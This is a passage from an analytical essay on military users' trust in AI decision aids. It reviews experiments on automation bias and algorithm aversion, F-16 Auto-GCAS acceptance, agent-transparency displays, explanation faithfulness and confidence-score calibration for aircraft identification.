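The largest experiment, the aeroplane survey described earlier, used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They found over-reliance among people with limited knowledge of AI and attribute it to a "beginner's bubble", in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

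It is unclear how much the people with the highest scores for AI background knew about AI. The score combined familiarity with AI, experience using it and two quiz questions, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both correctly. A fighter pilot with hundreds of hours on one classifier would have a different kind of knowledge, so the survey is a poor guide to what that pilot would do.

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair stand-in for the junior military personnel who would identify aircraft with such an aid. Kahn and colleagues later checked this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and comparing them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

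Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to give a first answer. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. In the harder rounds, one feature could be completely hidden, so the team measured errors only in the easier ones.

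| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as Kahn and colleagues count it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The denominators do not seem to support concluding from these figures that aversion was about eleven times as common as automation bias among the cadets. According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the paper's count of 516 easier rounds includes nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 such rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9).

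The AI's advice was right at random half the time, so it should have contradicted about half of the cadets' first answers, regardless of their skill. Excluding the rounds where the advice matched the first answer should therefore have left only about 260. The "aversion" figure apparently includes cadets who had the right answer, received matching advice and sensibly kept their answer.

The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it was. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Dividing the original errors by half of the rounds gives almost the same rates, 7.8% and 18.0%, which supports this reading of the denominators.

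The true rejection rate is harder to estimate. If half of the 516 recommendations were correct, the cadets changed their answers to match about 29 of those 258 and did not do so for the other 229. During practice, they had been right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, about 59 correct recommendations contradicted those answers, and the cadets rejected about 30 of the 59, or half. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, about 39 correct recommendations contradicted them, and the cadets rejected only about 10, or a quarter. On either assumption, the cadets followed wrong advice in roughly one in ten of the rounds where it contradicted a correct first answer.

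The cadets may well have rejected correct advice more readily than they followed wrong advice, though by much less than the published percentages suggest. They may also have been reluctant to change their first answer, whoever advised them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

This was also probably not algorithm aversion. The AI was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss in a task with two answers, so cadets who were right 77% of the time would have done worse by always following it. They could not know this because they received no feedback during the test. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to an adviser's reputation. The cadets distinguished between advisers' reputations more than the public did. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested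 source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person.

The public's greater willingness to follow wrong advice may also have been reasonable, because they were right on only 52% of the practice aircraft, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better calibrated, but the two groups answered three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their education.

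### Israeli personnel approving strikes

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a decision closer to firing a weapon. They built a replica of an AI system for military targeting, including its interface, and then ran two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged whether to approve strikes.

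Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was larger when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

One possible reason is accountability. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa's description of the research project, raises it as a reason to prefer human intelligence. An officer can question a colleague about a bad target and perhaps share the blame, but may feel solely responsible after approving a strike that an AI recommended. If so, the reluctance would be greatest where the most civilians could die, as it was here.

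Officers can prefer human advice and still follow an AI far too readily. Suppose they approve 80 of 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 70 of 100 that an AI recommends. If 20 of the AI's targets are wrong and the officers cannot tell them from the others, they will approve about 14 of those 20. To measure how often officers reject correct advice and accept wrong advice, an experimenter needs targets with a known right answer, as well as a comparison of approval rates.

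In the second experiment, participants also saw details behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky reports that this eliminated the gap between the two sources, but according to the more cautious abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Explanations can raise approval of both good and bad advice, so a smaller gap does not show that participants chose better.

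Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The main difficulty in applying it to air combat is that holding back is the safe choice for an officer in a headquarters, since the target will often still be there in an hour. A pilot who holds back 25 miles from a hostile fighter may die, so the same caution could disappear or even reverse in the air.

Findings from the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may not consider an AI's data at all, although researchers usually assume that they give it at least some consideration. The Centre recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. A pilot who is too busy to look at a label neither trusts nor distrusts it at that moment, but a count of outcomes would not distinguish this missed advice from a deliberate refusal.

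### French aircrew choosing between a controller and an AI

Only one of these experiments included people who fly in combat. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from French fighter squadrons. The scenario was close air support, an attack on ground targets near friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous drone with AI each supplied an aerial image of the supposed target, but the images showed different places. Participants had five seconds to choose one.

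Each source had a label giving its reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Every participant made 64 choices, four for each combination of labels. The researchers had picked pairs of images that were equally plausible in themselves, so participants had to rely mainly on the labels and the nature of the source.

| How often participants chose the AI's image | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
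| The AI was more reliable | 63% | 72% |
| Both were equally reliable | 40% | 29% |
| The controller was more reliable | 24% | 11% |

The older, experienced aircrew favoured the controller over an equally reliable AI by more than two to one, although Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The students' preference for the controller was weaker and not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was not significant either.

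That preference for the controller doesn't reduce accuracy, since two equally reliable sources are equally likely to be right. The first row shows under-trust. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the controller 70%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of their images is correct. The AI alone is right in 27% of all cases (0.9 × 0.3) and the controller alone in 7% (0.1 × 0.7), so the AI's image is the correct one 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. Participants who chose the controller in such a case gave up a good deal of accuracy. The aircrew chose the controller in 28% of the rounds where the AI was more reliable, but chose the AI in only 11% of the rounds where the controller was more reliable.

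The aircrew had flown real missions of this kind, in which a controller on the ground normally has to clear the pilot before any weapon is released, so following the controller is a drilled procedure as well as a preference. The aircrew may also have found it hard to believe that a trained controller was right only half the time, and assumed the controller was more accurate than labelled. Neither explanation requires suspicion of AI. Since the experienced group was also 14 years older on average, the study cannot separate the effect of flying experience from that of age.

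Earlier experiments of this kind disagree. Marchand and colleagues cite one at an air base, where people chose the automated source more often as the risk rose, and one with university students that found no significant difference. They conclude that automation bias was absent from their own study, but the study could detect only bias in choosing between two advisers, not a failure to check one adviser's claim against raw data. The pilot in the 40-mile case may have only the AI to ask, and aircrew who prefer a human controller could still accept the AI's label without looking at the radar page.

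### Which error is commoner

The experiments give some reason to expect military users to favour human advice or their own first answer over an AI's. Whether they reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice depends heavily on how accurate the system is, because an accurate system gives far more correct advice than wrong advice.

Suppose a pilot rejects 5% of correct recommendations and follows half of the wrong ones. Most observers would call this a serious automation bias. The table covers 100 recommendations to fire and, as in the earlier example, treats a wrong shot as nine times as harmful as a missed enemy.

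| Share of advice that is right | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Harm from rejecting | Harm from following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 90.0 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 22.5 |
| 99% | 4.95 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.5 |

When the AI's recommendations are 95% accurate, pilots reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice, but the rejections do much less harm. At 99% accuracy, the two errors do about equal harm. If pilots' habits stayed the same as the software improved, under-trust would cause a growing share of the harm. Their habits would probably change, though, because people tend to check a reliable system less.

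### Pilot culture and real defects

People who expect fighter pilots to refuse AI advice often point to their culture. Pilots train for years to make fast decisions alone, and their standing in a squadron depends on how well they make them. Deferring to a machine could feel like losing control or admitting that their skill matters less. Horowitz and Kahn cite a study by Chong and colleagues in which self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted an AI's advice, and high self-confidence could lead them to reject it unfairly. This may apply to fighter pilots, since air forces want them to be self-confident.

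The rival explanation is that pilots refuse systems that work poorly. A system may be accurate on average but interrupt at the wrong moment, or propose something no experienced pilot would do. Rejecting its advice would still count as refusal in an experiment. If an air force blames culture for these refusals, it will try to persuade its pilots rather than ask engineers to fix the system.

The French aircrew's choices are some evidence that pilots do not reject AI advice outright. When the AI was more reliable than the controller, most of the aircrew chose it, and they did so at least as often as the students. They based this choice on a printed percentage and had not seen the AI perform. Real refusals are more informative when they involve equipment that pilots use every day.

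### The system that takes over before a crash

The F-16 has such equipment. Richardson, Truong and colleagues identify collision with the ground as the leading cause of F-16 aircraft and pilot losses. Often nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that the pilot may have lost track of which way is up or passed out from the acceleration in a hard turn.

Older F-16s had a system that warned the pilot to pull up. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that it usually worked, but often at very low altitude, and that it gave nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. It also could not help an unconscious pilot.

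The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force put into routine service on the F-16 in 2014, can act without the pilot. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If almost no time remains to avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

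The hardest design question is when the system should step in, because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, for instance to attack a target. An F-16 diving at 500 knots and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 420 feet every second. Stepping in one second earlier would leave roughly that much more room for error, but would also interrupt some dives that the pilot was about to finish safely. Any alert threshold involves this trade-off, but a nuisance activation here also takes control from the pilot, which may spoil their aim during an attack.

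*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, a case study by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like the one they would choose themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) also credit the system's success to a close fit between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots, which in their account helped to produce a system that pilots would accept.

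Test pilots came to trust the automatic system once it rarely interrupted them needlessly, even though it took control from them. If loss of control were their main objection, they should have liked it less than the old warning, which left every decision to them. Their trust supports defects as an explanation more than it supports culture, though this was not a controlled comparison. The automatic system also takes over only when the pilot is about to hit the ground, when few people would object to losing control.

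The system's long delay can also be explained without resistance from pilots. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, traces the system to a prototype F-16 of the mid-1980s. The prototype worked, but the data storage of the time was inadequate for operational aircraft. The prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft eventually convinced the Pentagon, nearly 30 years after engineers developed the technology.

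### What F-16 pilots came to think of it

Once Auto-GCAS was in service, researchers began interviewing ordinary squadron pilots about it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews, which covered how pilots' opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, and what stories they had heard about it.

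*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots. Their trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. This matches research on other kinds of automation, so fighter pilots seem to decide what to trust much as other users do.

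Pilots had real saves to judge the system by. The first credited save was an F-16 over Syria. In 2016 the system recovered the aircraft of a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard, and the Air Force released the cockpit video. By then the system had saved four lives, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. The video shows the ground coming up and the aircraft pulling away from it, which is more convincing than a percentage in a briefing.

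The saves probably helped persuade sceptical pilots to trust the system, but a single survey cannot show how the same pilots felt beforehand, and interviews about how an opinion changed rely on memory. Trust also had little chance to affect reliance here, because the system works in the background unless the pilot intervenes and can therefore save even a pilot who dislikes it.

Trust in an AI that labels aircraft as hostile will be harder to build this way. The collision system relies on a terrain map that is mostly correct, whereas enemy aircraft may disguise their identity. An error by the collision system usually spoils a manoeuvre, but a wrong label may lead to the deaths of an airliner's passengers. A correct label also rarely produces a video like the student's, and the pilot may never learn that it was correct. The AI would also be advising on whom to attack, which is much closer to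 the core of a fighter pilot's job than avoiding the ground.

### Four pilots and a route planner

The French Air Force has studied pilots' refusal of tactical advice from an AI. In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues had four experienced Mirage 2000 pilots cross hostile territory in a simulator, bomb a target on time and return. The pilots had to stay below 10,000 feet and avoid surface-to-air missiles.

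An AI called PathOptim offered each pilot three routes. The green route stayed as far as possible from missile sites, the red route was the fastest even if it passed within their range, and the amber route was a compromise. During the flight, missile sites appeared or disappeared, and the pilot was supposed to refresh the routes, choose one and follow it. Soldiers with rocket launchers also appeared, and the pilots knew that PathOptim could not take them into account.

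The researchers inferred trust from what pilots did, with the help of eye tracking and a replay of each mission:

| What the pilot did | How the researchers coded it |
|---|---|
| Refreshed the routes when this was useful, and followed one | Trust |
| Refreshed them but followed none | Under-trust ("defiance") |
| Neither refreshed them nor followed one | Under-trust ("distrust") |
| Failed to refresh them although it was necessary | Overtrust |
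| Refreshed them because of the soldiers, whom PathOptim could not detect | Overtrust |

All four pilots bombed the target and survived. Each spent between 62% and 73% of the flight on a route that PathOptim had proposed. The share of events coded as trust varied much more across pilots, from 33% to 82%. The study had only four pilots, each facing between 6 and 13 events, so these percentages are weak evidence about fighter pilots in general.

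Donnot and colleagues found that pilots who used PathOptim more also tended to show more trust. Experience with the AI may have built trust, but the method could produce the same pattern by itself. The researchers counted each use as an event and each helpful use as trust, so a pilot who consulted PathOptim often would automatically collect more trust events.

The improvements they recommend suggest why pilots turned down some routes. The AI should consider features that affect safety, for example by sending the aircraft through a valley instead of over the hills. It should also help with manoeuvres such as tight turns, and tell the pilot how far the aircraft can stray from the route before the advice stops being valid. A pilot who saw that a route crossed a ridge, where radar could detect the aircraft, and flew up the valley instead would have been classed as defiant, but may have judged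 PathOptim quite accurately.

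## Explanations a pilot can use in seconds

PathOptim's colours showed the Mirage pilots a reason for each route at a glance. A "hostile" label is harder to explain, because it may depend on a radar signal, a missing IFF reply and a flight path, any of which could mislead. Transparency is how far a display shows what a system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Designers hope transparency will calibrate trust by helping people tell good advice from bad. Experiments partly support this, but most of them studied people directing simulated robots and drones.

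### Three levels of transparency

Most of these experiments are based on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means, and projects what will happen next. It divides the information that an interface should give about an automated agent into the same three levels. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the 40-mile case, with invented wording.

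| Level | What the display reveals | In the 40-mile case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | "HOSTILE. Propose shot at 28 miles." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Radar matches enemy fighter. No IFF reply. Came from enemy airfield." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | "Can fire at you in 45 seconds. Radar signal weak: could be another type." |

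The 0.85 score would also belong at level 3. At four words a second, a pilot would need about 8 seconds to read these 31 words, and longer to check any of the information. In those 8 seconds, the aircraft would get two and a half miles closer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. This may work for a robot choosing a route, since the operator can judge the plan by its likely result. It is riskier for identifying aircraft. "Can fire at you in 45 seconds" matters only if the aircraft is hostile, and without level 2 the pilot sees an alarming prediction but very little that would help to check whether it is.

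Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always raise trust. A display that reveals an agent is unreliable should lower trust in that agent.

The revised model, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), adds communication from the person to the agent. An operator who sees that a plan depends on an unimportant constraint can tell the agent to ignore it. In the 40-mile case, the AI might treat the lack of a scheduled friendly flight as evidence for its label, while the pilot has just heard on the radio that a damaged ally is coming home early. If the pilot could remove that reason with one press, the AI could recalculate its label. But if the pilot were mistaken about the ally, the new label would only repeat the pilot's error.

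### Choosing between an agent's plans

The best numbers come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

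The simplest display gave only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, using text and a chart of factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, for instance by making part of the chart transparent and adding a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
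| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct decisions in 8 missions (calculated) | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

With the plans alone, the students did little better than someone who always took the first recommendation, which would have been right five times in eight. With the fuller displays, they accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. This is good evidence of calibration, because a display that only made people suspicious would have made them reject more of the correct plans too. Showing uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong plans. Neither response time nor workload increased.

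Improvements of this size would matter in air combat. Suppose that 85 of 100 recommendations to fire are right, that a wrong shot does nine times as much harm as a missed enemy, and that pilots accept and reject recommendations at the same rates as the students. The total harm would then be equivalent to 81 missed enemies with the simplest display and 35 with the fullest. Never firing would mean 85 missed enemies.

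But pilots might not achieve those rates, because the students' task made the agent's mistakes unusually easy to find. The students had received the information that the agent had missed, and the reasons on the display were always accurate. Someone who had read the intelligence report could notice that the agent's reasons did not mention it. If a classifier misread a radar signal, the reason it displayed, "Radar matches enemy fighter", would itself be wrong, and the pilot might have nothing to compare it with. The students also had good reason to read the explanations, because the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight. Pilots may stop reading them if the AI is wrong once in a hundred times.

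### The price in time

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with a similar agent, also found better performance and better-calibrated trust with more transparent displays. Workload did not increase significantly, but people took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

Published accounts of the displays differ. Stowers and colleagues describe a basic display, one with reasons, and one with reasons and uncertainty. The 2018 paper appears to describe the same experiment, but in its account all three displays gave reasons, the second added projected outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. If the 2018 account is right, showing uncertainty improved performance beyond the improvement from projections, which Mercado's design could not establish.

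Stowers and colleagues called the added time a "small cost", and it probably was for students planning the defence of a base. But in the 40-mile case, the two aircraft get a mile closer for every three seconds the pilot spends reading.

Tove Helldin's 2014 experiment on target classification is closer to air combat, and its participants were fighter pilots. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes its three conditions: no automated support, a suggested classification, and a suggested classification with the reasoning behind it. Performance improved with transparency, but decisions took longer and workload rose. The display with reasoning contained far more information than the others, so a shorter explanation might have slowed decisions less. The pilots also thought they would become faster and more accurate with training.

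This is the most relevant result for a pilot with an AI classifier, and it is less favourable than Mercado's. If explanations improve identification only by slowing it down, they are useful at 40 miles but possibly harmful at 25. Another study that Chan reviews, by Rovira and colleagues (2014), gives some reason for optimism about busy pilots. It found that information about the context of an agent's decision improved performance in a surveillance task when demands on people were high, but not when they were low. However, high demand is different from a short deadline, and the early experiments on Chen's model did not test whether its benefits hold under time pressure.

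### When uncertainty stops helping

Chen's group also studied a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, sixty participants watched the robot's display while looking for threats in a virtual environment. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included projected outcomes as well as reasons. Also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement.

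Information about uncertainty helped Mercado's students but not the people watching the robot, probably because the two groups had different tasks. The students had to accept or reject a plan, and they could use the information to decide where to look for a problem. The people watching the robot answered questions about its state and plans, and knowing that it was unsure of a hazard's position would not have helped them much with those.

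Effects on trust are just as mixed. Trust rose with transparency in Mercado's experiment, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, reports that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and ease of use. An air force that chose the display its pilots said they trusted most could therefore reject the one that best helped them catch mistakes.

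### A reason that helped and a detail that did not

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested explanations of only a few words, which a pilot might realistically read. Participants guided a convoy of vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. In each scenario, an agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes, four of them correct. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

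In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Those who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than either other group, without rejecting more correct ones. The explanation did not slow them down or add to their workload. They also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, so ranking the displays by reported trust would have put the one that led to the best decisions last.

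Adding the age of the report cancelled most of the benefit. People may not have known how to use an hour-old fog report, since the fog could have cleared or thickened. A pilot who saw "Radar match, 20 seconds old" would similarly have to work out whether the match still applied to this aircraft or whether the software had since confused two tracks. The age of a reading can be vital evidence, so it should not always be left out. The display could hide the match once it is too old to rely on, or mark it as doubtful.

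In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and explanations helped much less. They appeared to harm people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency, and had little effect on the others. Explanations may be of little use to people who already have the facts they need. A pilot who can see the aircraft's altitude, route and transponder reply on one page might do as well without an explanation.

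### Explaining a machine-learning label

The agents in these experiments followed reasoning that a designer could write down. A machine-learning classifier calculates a score from its inputs in a very large number of small steps, so engineers need another method to explain the score.

One kind of explanation names the inputs that most affected the label. To find them, engineers can hide each input in turn and record how the score changes. If hiding the radar signal lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.40, and hiding the route lowers it only to 0.80, the display can give the radar signal as the main reason.

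Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases. The display might show the five recorded tracks that most resemble this one in the model's internal representation, with their true identities. A pilot who saw that two of the five were friendly aircraft with broken transponders would have good reason to hesitate. But the cases take time to study, and someone must already have established what those aircraft really were.

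A counterfactual explanation describes what would change the label the system gives a track. For example, the label might change to "neutral" if the aircraft were sending a civil transponder code. This is attractive in a cockpit because it gives the pilot something to check at once. It can also be useless, for instance if the smallest change that flips the label is a slight difference in the radar signal that no pilot could verify.

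Chan reports that Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared four kinds of explanation in 2009: why an agent had acted, why it had not acted, what it would do in another situation, and how to make it do something. Explaining why it had acted worked best for understanding, trust and acceptance of the agent's actions. Higher acceptance is an improvement only when the agent is right, and judging an explanation by how well people like it has the same problem.

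### Explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the label. Many explanations only approximate that calculation, and a reasonable method can produce a badly misleading one.

Suppose either a track's radar signal or its speed is enough for a classifier to label it hostile. Hiding the radar signal lowers the score only from 0.85 to 0.84, because the speed is still available, and hiding the speed has the same effect. Hiding both lowers the score to 0.30. The label therefore depends almost entirely on those two inputs, but a pilot given an explanation based on hiding one input at a time would see little effect from either. If the pilot then learned that both readings were doubtful, they would wrongly think the label was still reliable.

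Explanations in fluent English can reflect the classifier's calculation even less accurately. If a separate language model writes the explanation, it may have only the label and the sensor readings. It can then produce a good argument for why an aircraft with those readings might be hostile, regardless of how the classifier chose the label.

Engineers can test on the ground whether an explanation reflects how the model works. If an explanation identifies the radar signal as decisive, removing or altering that signal should change the label. Engineers can also scramble the model's learned values and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it does not reflect what the model learned. Pilots can't run these tests in flight, so the aircraft should display only types of explanation that have already passed them.

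### Explanations that persuade when the advice is wrong

Even an explanation that accurately describes the classifier's calculation can mislead the pilot. If the classifier labels an ally's aircraft hostile because its radar resembles an enemy's, the explanation "Radar matches enemy fighter" is accurate, but it gives the pilot a reason to believe the wrong label. Wrong labels usually have some evidence behind them, and explanations normally present that evidence.

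An explanation is more useful the more it differs between correct and wrong labels. In the 40-mile case, the pilot starts with an 85% estimate that the label is correct. If a convincing explanation accompanies 90% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, seeing one should raise that estimate only to about 86%, still below the 90% needed to justify firing in the earlier example. If convincing explanations accompanied only 30% of wrong labels, the estimate would rise to 94%. The pilot can't tell which case applies from the explanation, because the words are the same in both. Only tests on tracks with known identities can provide those percentages.

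Wright's experiments are some evidence that this danger is real. In the first, people who saw the reason and the age of the report accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw only the reason. But they accepted no more than people who saw no explanation, so the result points more to a lost benefit than to harm from explanations. In the second, explanations appeared to harm complacent people, which is closer to what critics of explanations fear.

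To measure persuasion, researchers need to record what people do as well as what they think of the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a comparison of several explanation methods in which each of 286 users saw one method. The comparison covers performance, efficiency and compliance as well as trust. Compliance is evidence about calibration only if researchers count compliance with right and wrong advice separately. The Israeli experiment on approving strikes, where explanations narrowed the gap between AI and human advice, could not do this.

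### An agent that is already turning

An agent that manoeuvres an aircraft is harder to explain than one that labels a track. Centaur learned by playing against itself, so it has no written rule for when to turn right. It learned which actions tended to lead to success in millions of simulated moments, and it may turn because of what the opponent could do half a minute later. By the time a pilot has read the reason for a turn, Centaur may be doing something else.

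For manoeuvres, it would make more sense to show the agent's intention in advance (Chen's level 1), together with the outcome it projects (level 3). A line on the map could mark the path the aircraft is about to fly, and a shaded area could mark the reach of the opponent's missiles. The pilot could then see whether the turn keeps the aircraft outside that area. These two levels are sufficient here because the pilot can compare the projection with the map.

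A command to fire is different because it can't be undone. The pilot needs to know why this aircraft is the target, and may also need to know why the agent recommends firing now instead of in ten seconds. If an agent was trained in simulated fights where every opponent was an enemy, it can do little to explain why this aircraft is the target. It would have to pass on the reasons from whatever system identified the aircraft, and the pilot should be able to see that they came from that system.

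Experiments on such displays should include some wrong cues among the right ones and count how many of each the pilots follow. Asking pilots for their opinions is easier, and Test Pilot School students gave useful information about an agent's behaviour by rating how appropriate its dogfighting was. But such ratings can't establish whether an explanation would lead a pilot to refuse a bad shot.

### In the cockpit and on the ground

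The claim that explanations calibrate trust is fairly well supported when people have other evidence and some time to compare it, but much less so when they have only seconds. Mercado and Wright found benefits without slower responses. Stowers and Helldin found slower responses, and Helldin's experiment is the one that involved fighter pilots and targets. None of these studies tested people who had 45 seconds to respond and faced an opponent who might fire first.

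A pilot in flight could probably use three symbols in fixed positions, one each for the IFF reply, the radar match and the route. Each symbol could show whether that evidence suggests the aircraft is hostile, suggests it is not, or is missing. Once the pilot had learned the positions, they could read the symbols much faster than 31 words. The symbols would also show evidence against the label, which a list of reasons for it would omit. If the IFF and radar symbols indicated a hostile aircraft but the route symbol indicated otherwise, the pilot would know to ask the controller about civil traffic. Chen and colleagues also favour simple graphics that combine several pieces of information, though a pilot still has to know what each symbol leaves out.

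That knowledge belongs in the briefing. The Mirage pilots knew before take-off that PathOptim could not detect soldiers with rocket launchers, and they didn't need a reminder on the display. A briefing on a classifier could cover the types of aircraft it confuses, the inputs it relies on most, and what engineers changed since the last flight. This information helps a pilot interpret a short explanation and doesn't need to be on the screen at 40 miles.

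Similar past cases and counterfactuals suit the debriefing, when the pilot can spend ten minutes on one label. The squadron could replay the track without the radar signal and see whether the label changes. If the aircraft's true identity is known by then, the pilot learns whether the explanation gave a real reason or only a plausible one. If its identity is still unknown, the pilot can learn how the model reached its label but should not become more confident that the label was right.

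## Showing confidence and alternative identifications

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, such as the 0.85 in the 40-mile case. A pilot can read a score faster than an explanation and could use it to decide how carefully to check the label. To do that, the pilot has to know how often tracks with that score turn out to be hostile.

### When a score is a probability

A typical neural network calculates a raw number for each possible label, then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A badly trained network also produces such scores, so their form is no evidence that they are probabilities.

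To find out, engineers run the model on tracks whose identities they know, group the tracks by score, and count how many in each group were hostile. In this invented test, two models each scored 800 tracks:

| Score | Tracks in the group | Hostile, model A | Hostile, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.55 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 105 (52%) |
| Near 0.70 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| Near 0.85 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 140 (70%) |
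| Near 0.95 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 162 (81%) |

Model A is calibrated, so a pilot can read its confidence score of 0.85 as a probability, but Model B is overconfident, so a pilot should read the same score from it as 0.70.

Engineers can often correct this without retraining the model. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide the raw numbers by a constant, T, before the final step. With only two labels, the score depends on z, the amount by which the raw number for "hostile" exceeds the other one:

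score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 1, a score of 0.85 corresponds to a z of about 1.73. With T = 2, the same track scores 0.70, and model B's other scores are also close to the shares in the table. The correction makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it does not help the model separate hostile aircraft from others because the ranking of the tracks stays the same. A model that scored every track 0.85 would be perfectly calibrated in a test where 85% of tracks were hostile, but its scores would not help the pilot tell which tracks were hostile.

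The size and content of the test also matter. A count of 170 in 200 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but 17 in 20 has a margin of about 16. Air forces have few recordings of enemy aircraft in combat, so many test tracks would probably come from exercises and simulations, where aircraft may behave differently.

A calibrated score can also become wrong when the mix of traffic changes. If half the tracks in the test were hostile but only 1 in 10 is hostile today, a score of 0.85 means about a 39% chance that the track is hostile, even if each kind of aircraft looks the same as it did in the test. Engineers can adjust for this if they know today's mix, but at the start of a war they may have to guess it.

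### Unfamiliar aircraft, jamming and decoys

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide a total score among them. If it was trained on four types of aircraft and a track comes from a fifth, one of the four may still score 0.85. That score means only that the track resembles that type more than the other three.

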